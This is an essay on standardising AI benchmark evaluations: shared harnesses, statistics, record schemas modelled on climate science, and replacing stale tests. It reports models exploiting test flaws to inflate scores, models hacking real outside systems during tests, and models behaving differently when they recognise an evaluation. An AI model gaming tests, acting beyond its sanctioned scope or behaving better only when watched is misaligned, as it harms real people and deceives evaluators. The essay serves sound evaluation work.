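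Nobody has set up the same arrangement for frontier language models. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that, as a short-term measure, AI companies agree on shared methods for running open benchmarks, which would amount to a fixed-condition track.

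This track would show whether one model does better than another under the same conditions, and whether a developer's new model improves on its previous one. It would not show the most a model can do. For example, GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long task so that the model does not lose track. A shared harness without compaction would make GPT-5.5 look weaker than it is.

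The choice of shared harness could also favour one company. OpenAI gives the command-line version of its own Codex as a suitable example. Codex is open source, so rivals could inspect it, but they might reasonably object that OpenAI's models have had more training with it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses a small set of reusable harnesses for all the models it compares. When it changed its test software and added tasks, it retested models under the new setup. An AI core could do the same with harnesses that no participating developer had written.

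Best-effort results show that a model can do at least this much, but a higher score may only mean that one company's engineers spent longer on their prompts. OpenAI recommends labelling comparisons of these results as comparisons between whole systems. The difference between a model's best-effort score and its score with the shared harness shows how much the shared harness holds the model back. If most models gain five points from their developers' own harnesses and one gains 35, the shared harness probably suits that model badly.

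Best-effort runs should be compulsory for tests of dangerous abilities. Developers work for high scores on most tests, but a low score is reassuring when the test is whether a model can break into computer networks, so they have less reason to try hard. Organisers would have to set a minimum level of effort. OpenAI already sets one for outside evaluators of its models' capabilities, asking them to run at least a baseline in Codex.

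Developers must also avoid tuning their prompts on the questions used for the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of a test's items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 400 tasks, that would leave only 80 to 120 for the final score, too few to separate models with similar scores. A core battery should therefore come with separate practice tasks.

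### Setting each condition

The rules below are an illustration. Developers would record the details of each run in a common schema.

| Condition | Fixed-condition track | Best-effort track |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One shared harness, plus a second on a sample of tasks | Developer's choice |
| Tools | Command line and file editor | Developer's choice |
| Reasoning budget | One limit, plus a sample of tasks at ten times the limit | Developer's choice, with total cost |
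| Attempts | Five per task, all reported | Any number, all reported |
| System prompt | Short shared text for ability tests, the product's own for behaviour tests | Developer's choice |
| Safeguards | Separate runs with and without | Separate runs with and without |
| Judge model | Two shared judges | The same two judges |
| Internet access | Off | Off unless the task needs it |

Both tracks use the same judges because NAAIMES advises that scoring should always be comparable. It also advises that the need to standardise how models produce their answers depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

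Faults in the test environment can distort a comparison even when every model faces the same ones. In the third joint exercise, the models ran into bugs in the virtual machine on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, and UK AISI thinks more capable models would probably have solved them. If so, a faulty environment would make the gap between strong and weak models look larger than it is. Before each round, organisers should run a known solution to every task to check that the environment accepts it. The same model can also perform differently on different hosting services, so developers should test it on the service that customers use.

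**Reasoning budget.** Developers let users choose settings such as "medium" or "high", but one company's "high" may allow far more computation than another's. A limit in tokens or dollars is easier to compare, though tokens differ between models and prices change. Organisers could run every task at a moderate limit, then rerun one task in ten at ten times that limit. This would at most double the cost, while rerunning every task at the higher limit could multiply it by 11. If scores on the rerun tasks rose sharply, readers would know that the main score understated what the model could do.

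The cost of a success can be more informative than the success rate. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. Suppose one model breaks into a network on 5% of attempts at $10 each, and another on 40% of attempts at $120 each. An attacker would pay an average of $200 per success with the first model and $300 with the second, although the first looks far less dangerous by success rate.

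**Attempts.** Suppose that model A has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, both score about 60%. If one success in five attempts is enough, A scores 99% and B scores 60%. If all five attempts must succeed, A scores 8% and B still scores 60%. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a hospital cares more about success on every attempt. If developers submit the result of every attempt, readers can calculate both measures.

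In ability tests, a short shared system prompt keeps developers from adding hints about the tasks. But a company may rely on its own system prompt to make its model behave well, so a behaviour test without that prompt would not show how the model behaves in the company's product.

**Safeguards.** Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that test results can mislead if readers see only those with safeguards or only those without. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the knowledge to help, which matters if someone steals its weights or finds a jailbreak, while a model that agrees to help may know too little to do much harm. They surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its model o1. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5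 covered only the version with safeguards, and Anthropic's tests related to weapons of mass destruction covered only a "low-refusal" version.

"Without safeguards" also needs a definition. Bowen and colleagues note that Anthropic did not make clear how often its low-refusal version refused, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" persistently refused some requests. Developers should report how many tasks the model refused in these runs. If a model refused 40 tasks it could have solved in a 400-task test, its score would be ten percentage points too low.

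**Judge model.** In the joint exercise on agents, two judge models disagreed with human reviewers about whether an agent had behaved safely in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the reviewers, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If a judge is equally lenient to every model, the ranking may still be right, although all the scores will be too high. But a judge may favour answers that resemble its own, and the best judges are made by the companies whose models are being tested. Organisers could use judges from two developers and have people check a sample of verdicts on each model.

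Scoring rules also have to cover cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting those successes. If two developers treated such cases differently, their published figures could differ by a factor of about two even if their models were equally capable.

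**Internet access.** An agent with internet access may find the answers online or do real damage. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the evaluators had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

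Evaluators may not know that a model has internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The harness should therefore try to connect to an outside address before each run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

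### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators cannot simply stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its automated behaviour audit and judged that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, readers do not know how far to adjust the audit's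 results.

Evaluators can estimate the effect by changing what they tell the model and keeping everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a developer could greatly improve its score on a behaviour test by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

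A core battery could run each behaviour task with and without such a line and report both results. A large difference would be a clear warning. A small one would be ambiguous, because the model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have already guessed that it was being tested. With 100 runs of each version, a fall from 34% to 7% would stand out, but evaluators would need about 2,400 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 57% to 53%.

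GPT-5.5 appeared to recognise a test and still performed well. The evaluation group Apollo Research led it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. In 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. OpenAI reports that the model answered almost every question correctly.

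Bad behaviour should count even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British hacking test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Evaluators should therefore not excuse an attack because the model wrote "this is probably a test". Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence, since the model may act differently when it thinks the consequences are real.

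### How many tasks and how many runs

Even under identical conditions, chance affects the scores. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 400 tasks once each, and A solves 62% and B 58%.

The simplest calculation treats the results as two separate samples. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/400) ≈ 0.035,

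or about 3.5 percentage points. The 4-point gap is hardly larger than that.

But the models attempted the same tasks, and both will tend to solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones. Only the tasks on which they differ affect the gap. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 198 | 50 |
| A fails | 34 | 118 |

A alone solves 50 tasks and B alone solves 34, and the difference of 16 is the 4-point gap. The paired standard error is

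√[((50 + 34)/400 − (16/400)²)/400] ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 points. Pairing gives a more precise answer from the same data, but the gap is still inconclusive. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, so the models may be equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap, the organisers would need about 1,000 paired tasks, or about 2,300 per model if they treated the results as separate samples. Evaluators can only do the paired calculation if they know which tasks each model solved, so an archive should hold results for each task as well as averages. Organisers could do this without publishing the questions.

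Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the models themselves, which may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Every Eval Ever* found this variation when it repeated WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge that calls for random sampling. With the same models and settings, about 92% of the individual scores matched those HELM had published. NAAIMES warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests from different users.

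Climate scientists deal with a similar problem by running the same model several times with the same forcings but slightly different starting conditions. Because weather is chaotic, each run, or ensemble member, produces a different sequence of warm and cool years. The spread between the runs shows how much of a result is due to chance. CMIP6 required only one run of each compulsory experiment because computer time is limited, but Eyring and colleagues strongly encouraged centres to submit at least three historical runs.

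Repeating an AI test reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose half the variance in the paired example comes from randomness between runs, and half from some tasks suiting A and others suiting B. With five runs per task, the first half shrinks to a fifth, and the standard error falls from 2.3 points to about 1.8. A 4-point gap would then probably be real. But even with unlimited runs, the standard error would stay at about 1.6, because the 400 tasks are only a sample of the work the models might do. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, use statistical models that can separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is.

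For the same number of runs, new tasks usually reduce the standard error more than repeats do. Under the same assumptions, 2,000 tasks run once each would give a standard error of about 1 point, against 1.8 for 400 tasks run five times. But good tasks take a lot of work to write, and repeats can reveal behaviour that a single run would miss. If the chance of unsanctioned action in the British hacking test was nine in 43 and runs were independent, a single run would have missed it 79% of the time, while ten runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing it at least once.

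Terminal-Bench 4.0, the baseline in the illustrative core, has 66 tasks. Under the same assumptions, running each task five times gives a standard error of more than 4 points for the gap between two different models. The error would be smaller for two versions of one model, because they tend to fail the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 2.1 points over Claude Fable 5.1 on this test is about half a standard error. Organisers should add tasks or treat the two models as tied.

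## Recording the conditions in a shared schema

### What published results leave out

Readers can compare two scores only if they know the conditions behind each, and public records rarely include them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much is missing from results in the *Every Eval Ever* repository. They used software to match the different spellings of each model, benchmark and metric to a single name, then to check which fields in each record had a value. On 4 June 2026 the collection had about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

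| Finding | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack a basic setting | Combinations of one model, one benchmark and one metric (48,698 of 50,461) |
| Developers filled in 0.0% of basic settings, outsiders 16.6% | Average over the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported |
| 98.2% have a single reporter | Pairs of model and benchmark (49,865 in all) |
| 51.9% show a large disagreement | Groups of scores from two or more organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric (94 of 181) |

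The audit's standard is low, since a record could pass with no information about the system prompt or the safeguards. For an ordinary test, the audit checks only for the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it also checks for the harness, the steps it ran and the limits it imposed. Even so, the length limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent test had both the steps and the limits.

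The figure of 0.0% for developers may understate what they disclosed. The software checked a database, and people and programs had copied many of its entries from leaderboards and papers. If a developer gave the temperature in a system card but whoever copied the score left it out, the audit counted it as missing. The database also doesn't separate developers from outsiders reliably. In July 2026 EvalEval, the coalition behind both projects, compiled a list of problems with the schema. This *Review summary* includes an unresolved complaint that contributors are inconsistent in how they use the field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Still, the companies' own documents have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found no full account of elicitation in any of the three reports it examined.

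The measured share of results with a single reporter depends on how well the software matches names. If it treats two spellings of a benchmark as two benchmarks, it counts a result with two reporters as two results with one reporter each. In samples of 200, the software matched names correctly for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had several reporters, and only 7.2% of those pairs showed a large disagreement, presumably because most had no scores on the same metric to compare. The 51.9% therefore does not mean that half of all published scores are in dispute. A disagreement counts as large if it exceeds 5% of the metric's range, a threshold that does not allow for chance. Suppose two organisations test the same model on different random samples of 200 questions, and the model can answer 60% of such questions. Their scores will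 differ by more than five points about 28% of the time.

Some gaps are too wide for that explanation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, GPT-5's score ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis.

### How CMIP makes files comparable

CMIP had a similar problem about 25 years ago. Its first two phases collected only averages over time for most variables, and monthly series for a few, such as surface temperature and rainfall. In 2000 the organisers asked for many more variables, including some daily ones. According to Durack and colleagues, it soon became clear that contributors and users would benefit from detailed specifications, including uniform file formats and standard names, units and dimensions.

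Without a shared schema, one climate centre might store rainfall in millimetres per day and another in kilograms per square metre per second, and the two numbers would differ by a factor of 86,400. CMIP files use the second unit and the short name *pr*, along with a longer name, *precipitation_flux*, from the Climate and Forecast conventions, a naming standard for many kinds of weather and climate data. File names follow a fixed pattern that includes the variable, the model, the experiment and the run. The code for a run, such as r2i1p1f1, identifies the ensemble member, the starting state, the version of the model's physics and the set of forcings.

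CMIP has a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted values, for many of these entries. The simulation of the period since 1850 is always labelled "historical", never "20th century" or "hist". A centre registers its model's name before publishing any data, and its files may use only that name.

Centres can automate this work with the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR), free software from the programme at Lawrence Livermore. CMOR takes a model's raw numbers, looks up each variable's definition, checks the units and dimensions, and writes the labelled file. Centres may use other software if their files pass the same checks.

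CMIP also has to decide which variables to collect. For CMIP7, the organisers combined many projects' requests into one, so that projects that want the same quantity use the same definition. Dunne and colleagues write that CMIP7 will update its requests periodically and aims to make supplying data less of a burden. CMIP7 also requires a short structured description of each model, called Essential Model Documentation, which covers the model's components, its grids and the main publications about it. This form is much shorter than the questionnaires used in CMIP6, so it leaves out a lot, but a centre is more likely to finish it.

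CMOR is probably the most useful precedent for AI. A harness already has the model's name, the settings and the number of calls. If the harness also wrote the record, nobody would have to type those details or remember to include them.

### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* provides most of the structure an AI archive would need. Its organisers received structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks.

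| Block | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Schema version, record ID, time of entry, who reported the result | Time of the run |
| Model | Developer and model name | Hosting platform or local software, number of parameters |
| Configuration | Name and version of the harness | Temperature, length limit, prompt template, tools, other limits |
| Results | Name of the test, source of its data, definition of the metric, score | Uncertainty, judge model |
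| Individual answers (the whole block is optional) | Item ID, type of interaction, input, how the harness extracted the answer, score | Fingerprint of the item, tokens used, response time, errors |

One field records whether contributors copied a result from a document or produced it by running the test. Another records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. The schema has separate fields for when the test ran and when someone created the record, but only the second is compulsory. Leaving the test date optional is a weakness for models that change every few weeks.

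The schema records whether the evaluator reached a model through a company's servers or ran it on their own machines, but contributors seldom supply this information. The hosting platform is absent or "unknown" in 98% of rows.

A contributor who does not know a setting should leave it out of the configuration block, so that the gap is visible. *Every Eval Ever* reports that contributors gave the temperature in 23% of rows on average, with each of 31 reporting formats weighted equally. The audit's figure for temperature is lower because it weights every combination equally, so a few large, poorly documented sources dominate it.

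**Results.** The schema records each metric's range and whether lower is better, because a score of 0.31 is good for a measure of toxic language and poor for a measure of working code. Readers may also need to know how the metric was calculated. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if the evaluator averages the error over tokens and 8.79 if they average it over words, even though the total error is the same.

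**Individual answers.** A companion file has one line for each item, with the model's answer or, for an agent, the full sequence of messages and tool calls. The software can also compute a hash of each item, a short code derived from the text that changes if the text changes. Hashes of the questions and reference answers revealed that the rerun of one HELM benchmark had used different questions under the same question numbers.

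The organisers included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others were likely to have the information. This rule is sensible for collecting existing results, but it favours facts that people are used to reporting, and a core battery would need some that they seldom report.

### STREAM and Inspect logs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers much of what is missing. It sets out 28 criteria, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for how developers should describe tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A report should state which safeguards were active, how often the model refused, how the evaluators tried to get the best performance, and whether anyone checked the judge model against human judgements. It should also give the score that would count as worrying and state whether the evaluators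 chose it before the test.

The conditions to record include the answer format, which can change the result of a comparison. When OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory troubleshooting questions with one correct option each, it scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives the scores in that format as 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. A reader who compared o3's 44% with o1's 59% would conclude that the newer model was much worse.

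But STREAM is a standard for prose, and applying it takes judgement. In that study, two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. An archive could not review thousands of records this way.

Inspect AI, UK AISI's harness, instead automatically logs the task, dataset, software versions, settings, steps, running times and a trace of each attempt, according to *Every Eval Ever*. But its logs don't include what happened outside the harness, such as engineers spending three weeks improving the prompt, or the company running the test four times before and discarding the results. An AI archive could take its automatic capture from Inspect, its format from *Every Eval Ever* and many of its questions from STREAM.

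### Partial records or complete ones

*Every Eval Ever* accepts partial records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. According to the audit, only 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations would have qualified if the repository had required just the basic settings.

Ghosh and colleagues take the same approach and show readers what is missing without giving grades or refusing records. They argue that checklists and forms duplicate work and that developers have not widely adopted them. EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards* encourages developers to document their settings and offers a verification mark to organisations that submit results through their own accounts. So far the voluntary approach has produced incomplete records. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the information in a 28-field schema, the equivalent of three fields.

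A core battery does not have to accommodate old results, since developers would run its tests after the organisers had published the schema. Its purpose is comparison, which a single missing field can prevent. The archive should therefore reject any core record that lacks a required field and return a list of the faults. *Every Eval Ever* already has software that lets contributors check a file before submitting it.

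If a field is mandatory, people may enter "unknown" because it is the easiest answer. The schema should instead offer a few specific reasons for a missing value, such as "does not apply", "the provider does not allow this setting to be changed" and "withheld, but an independent body has seen it".

The rules should also depend on who ran the test. A developer always knows which weights it tested, so it should have to identify them. An outside evaluator often cannot find out, so it should be able to enter "not disclosed by the developer". Otherwise a developer could keep independent results out of the archive by refusing to answer questions.

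### A required set for frontier models

The following set is an illustration. The last column shows how far the existing schemas go.

| Group | Required fields | Existing schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Record ID, schema version, date of the run, evaluator, relationship to the developer | *Every Eval Ever* requires all but the date of the run |
| Model | Registered ID, hashes of the weights and system prompt, reasoning setting, host | *Every Eval Ever* requires the ID; STREAM asks for the exact version |
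| Safeguards | State, number of refusals | STREAM asks for both; *Every Eval Ever* has no named field |
| Test | ID, edition, number of items, hash of the items | *Every Eval Ever* requires the data source; STREAM asks for the number of items |
| Harness | Name, version, tools, internet access | *Every Eval Ever* requires the name and version but accepts "unknown" |
| Elicitation | Track, token limit, temperature, staff hours, computing cost of tuning | Settings are optional in *Every Eval Ever*; STREAM asks for methods and limits |
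| Scoring | Metric, direction, judge versions, hash of the judges' instructions, agreement with people | The judge is optional in *Every Eval Ever*; STREAM asks for it |
| Attempts | Full runs so far, attempts planned, completed and excluded, hash of the log | Individual answers are optional in *Every Eval Ever*; STREAM asks for the number of runs |
| Result | Score, standard error, cost | *Every Eval Ever* requires only the score |
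| Test recognition | How the evaluator looked for it, share of attempts, ID of a paired run | Neither has a named field |

A harness could fill in most of these 41 fields. Developers would have to supply the rest, including staff hours and the state of the safeguards.

The schema needs a controlled vocabulary for safeguards, perhaps "production", "reduced" and "off", and a count of refusals to show whether safeguards recorded as "off" were in fact off. A model can score lower with its safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that removed them had damaged the model.

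Elicitation effort is harder to measure. An expert can do more in an hour than a beginner, and people outside the company can't easily check the total hours. Even a rough number would be informative, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test means much more after 240 hours of effort than after two. STREAM's sample text, about an imaginary model, uses the 240-hour figure for a team's work on developing ways round the safeguards.

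The judge's version matters because companies update judge models as often as other models, and a new version may apply the same instructions differently. The hash of the instructions would show whether anyone had reworded them.

The attempts fields deal with two ways a company could make its results look better than they are. It could run the whole test several times and submit the best run. If chance typically moves a score by two points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average. It could also exclude unfavourable attempts as technical failures. Suppose it excludes 30 of 300 attempts and finds misbehaviour in 12 of the remaining 270, a rate of 4.4%. The rate over all 300 could be anywhere from 4% to 14%, depending on what happened in the excluded attempts.

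How a developer measures test recognition matters as much as the number it reports. A judge that reads the model's written reasoning will miss any suspicions of being tested that the model does not write down, while a developer that examines the model's internal activity may catch some of them. The paired run is the same test with an added line telling the model it is being tested.

### Two records and one comparison

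The two companies in this example, their models and all the numbers are invented. The test is the set of impossible hacking tasks from the illustrative core, and the score is the share of the 300 attempts (three per task) that include an unauthorised attack. Alder Labs submits this record:

```json
{
  "record_id": "core-0412",
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "run_date": "2027-02-09",
  "evaluator": "alder-labs",
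  "relationship": "first_party",
  "model": {
    "id": "alder-labs/alder-3-20270201",
    "weights_hash": "a91f04",
    "system_prompt_hash": "77c0e2",
    "reasoning": "high",
    "host": "alder-api"
  },
  "safeguards": {"state": "off", "refusals": 4},
  "test": {
    "id": "impossible-hacking",
    "edition": "2027a",
    "items": 100,
    "items_hash": "5e2d9b"
  },
  "harness": {
    "name": "core-harness",
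    "version": "1.3.0",
    "tools": ["command_line", "file_editor"],
    "internet": false
  },
  "elicitation": {
    "track": "fixed",
    "token_limit": 2000000,
    "temperature": "not_adjustable",
    "staff_hours": 0,
    "tuning_cost_usd": 0
  },
  "scoring": {
    "metric": "unauthorised_attack_rate",
    "lower_is_better": true,
    "judges": ["judge-a/4.1", "judge-b/2.0"],
    "judge_prompt_hash": "c3386a",
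    "human_agreement": 0.91
  },
  "attempts": {
    "full_runs": 1,
    "planned": 300,
    "completed": 300,
    "excluded": 0,
    "log_hash": "e80b17"
  },
  "result": {"score": 0.09, "standard_error": 0.021, "cost_usd": 3400},
  "test_recognition": {
    "method": "judge_reads_reasoning",
    "share": 0.31,
    "paired_run": "core-0413"
  }
}
```

(Real hashes are much longer.) A rival, Birch AI, submits a record for its own model with a score of 0.03. The gap of six points is about two and a half times its standard error, so Birch's model appears to be better behaved. Before anyone draws that conclusion, the archive's software compares the two records:

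| Step | Alder | Birch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does every required field have a permitted value? | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| 2. Are the edition and items the same? | 2027a, 5e2d9b | 2027a, 5e2d9b | Continue |
| 3. Are the metric and its direction the same? | Attack rate, lower is better | Attack rate, lower is better | Continue |
| 4. Are the track, tools, limits and harness the same? | Version 1.3.0 | Version 1.3.1, otherwise the same | Look up the change |
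| 5. Are the safeguards in the same state? | Off, 4 refusals | Off, 6 refusals | Continue |
| 6. Did both submit every attempt from a single run? | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 | Continue |
| 7. Are the judges and their instructions the same? | judge-b/2.0 | judge-b/2.1 | Stop |
| 8. Did the models recognise the test equally often? | 31% | 58% | Add a warning |

At step 4 the software looks up the harness version in a list of versions that the organisers consider equivalent. Version 1.3.1 is on the list because it only corrected a spelling mistake in a menu, so the check continues. Without the list, every trivial update would make new results incomparable with old ones.

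The different judge versions at step 7 are an obstacle, but the archive can remove it. It has the transcripts of all 300 of Birch's attempts, so it scores them again with version 2.0. This older judge finds 21 unauthorised attacks, while the newer one had found nine, so Birch's rate rises from 3% to 7%.

The software now allows the comparison, with a warning about test recognition. Alder's rate is 9% and Birch's is 7%, but the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the test does not show which model behaves better. Most of Birch's apparent lead came from the judge. The paired runs are also worth checking, because Birch's model suspected a test much more often and may have behaved better for that reason.

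Some differences cannot be corrected afterwards. If Birch had left its safeguards on, the archive could not have compared the two companies' results until Birch reran the test without them. If the companies had used different editions of the test, the archive could have compared their results only on the tasks in both editions.

### How schemas fail

According to EvalEval, contributors to *Every Eval Ever* who used their own software filled in the free-text field for the harness name in many different ways. Reviewers suggested "custom" as a standard entry, and others preferred "unknown", but neither would help a reader decide whether two harnesses were the same. A core battery should require registered harness names, and a hash of the code for any harness built in-house.

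Another complaint is that HELM's "mean win rate", which summarises several benchmarks, has the same form in the schema as a score on one benchmark. One user had to write rules to guess which was which. A required field with two permitted values, one for each kind of score, would solve this.

*Every Eval Ever* lists one model under two names among its most frequently tested models. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" ranks seventh with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" ranks eighth with 604. Combined, they would rank second.

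One name can also cover several models. Ghosh and colleagues found two scores for Llama 3.2 on the exam MMLU-Pro, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. The audit's name-matching software can make this worse because it deliberately treats compressed copies of a model as the original, although compression can lower scores. Developers in a core battery should register an ID for each configuration before they test it, as climate centres do. The hash of the weights would then reveal any ID that covered two models.

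*Every Eval Ever* tells contributors to omit what they do not know, but one of its converters breaks this rule. When a log from the harness lm-eval has no numeric score for an item, the converter enters 0.0 and marks the answer wrong. If 20 of 400 tasks crashed, an otherwise correct score would be up to five points too low. The error would be more dangerous in a test that counts misbehaviour, where zero means the model behaved well, because a crashed attempt would be recorded as safe behaviour.

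Required fields can have the same problem. The project suggests that contributors who do not know the harness enter "unknown" for both its name and its version. The record then passes validation without any information about the harness. EvalEval has not yet decided whether to accept "unknown" in every field.

Developers may refuse to publish their system prompts, the design of their safeguards or the methods they used to get the best performance, because some of this is commercially sensitive and some would help attackers. A developer can instead publish a hash of its system prompt, which lets readers see whether the prompt changed between two runs. It should add the same secret random text to the prompt before hashing it each time, so that a rival can't guess at the prompt and check each guess against the hash. The hash doesn't show how much the prompt changed, since a new date and a new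 paragraph about hacking would each produce a completely different hash.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show confidential details that readers need for their assessment to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. This works well for judging whether one company's elicitation was thorough, but less well for comparing companies. If one institute has seen Alder's methods and another has seen Birch's, each can vouch for what it saw, but nobody knows whether the two set-ups were alike. For each core test, the same body should therefore examine every developer's confidential fields and publish which records it considers comparable.

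## Replacing leaked or outdated tests without losing comparability

The DECK hardly changes, so scientists can use it to compare one generation of climate models with the next. An AI core battery would become less useful much faster, because its items would leak into training data and become too easy for the best models. Keeping the old items would gradually make the scores meaningless, but replacing them would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

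### How fast AI tests wear out

Artificial Analysis has revised its index at least five times since it launched version 4 in January 2026. Of the 14 evaluations it has retired, five are older versions of tests in the current index and nine have no successor there. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models all scored close to the maximum. It added a test of banking customer service in June and had removed it by late October.

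These changes move scores even when the models stay the same. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4 replaced version 3. In August, better grading raised scores slightly. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 in September but 57 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October after adding two tests, upgrading three and removing three. A reader comparing the two scores would think Astra had got worse.

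Leaks are harder to measure because developers rarely publish their training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites research from January 2026 in which leaks inflated scores more when more items had leaked and when the model was larger. If so, leaks distort comparisons between models as well as raising scores.

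26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 on BenchRisk, an independent rating of benchmark quality (MLCommons, 2026). AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scored 75, though MLCommons expects it to degrade too. Even developers with policies against training on tests have trouble keeping test items out of their huge training datasets.

### Four ways to supply test items

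| Items | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can repeat the test and look for mistakes | They end up in training data |
| Private, held by a third party | They stay useful longer | Outsiders cannot check them, and the developer may see them during testing |
| Used once | No model has met them before | Somebody has to keep writing new ones |
| Generated by software | The supply is almost unlimited | Models can learn the pattern, and versions may differ in difficulty |

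Benchmark makers already combine these approaches. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. It also has reserve prompts that no model has processed. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests with private items or held-out answers make up 60% of the score, a majority for the first time.

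When an evaluator tests a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt in plain text, including private test items. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust that they work. The problem would be worse for a core battery, because developers would need the items to run the tests themselves, often on unreleased models.

Single-use items avoid the problem but require a steady supply of new ones. Suppose the core includes 100 hacking tasks. Replacing them every quarter would take 400 new tasks a year, which is feasible. If a developer tested a new version every week and needed fresh tasks each time, it would use 5,200 a year. Organisers could save new tasks for the quarterly full run and let developers reuse older ones in between.

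Software can produce new test items by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem or the layout of a simulated computer network. This works best when the answer can be calculated. It works less well for tests of behaviour, where a small change of wording may change which responses are sensible.

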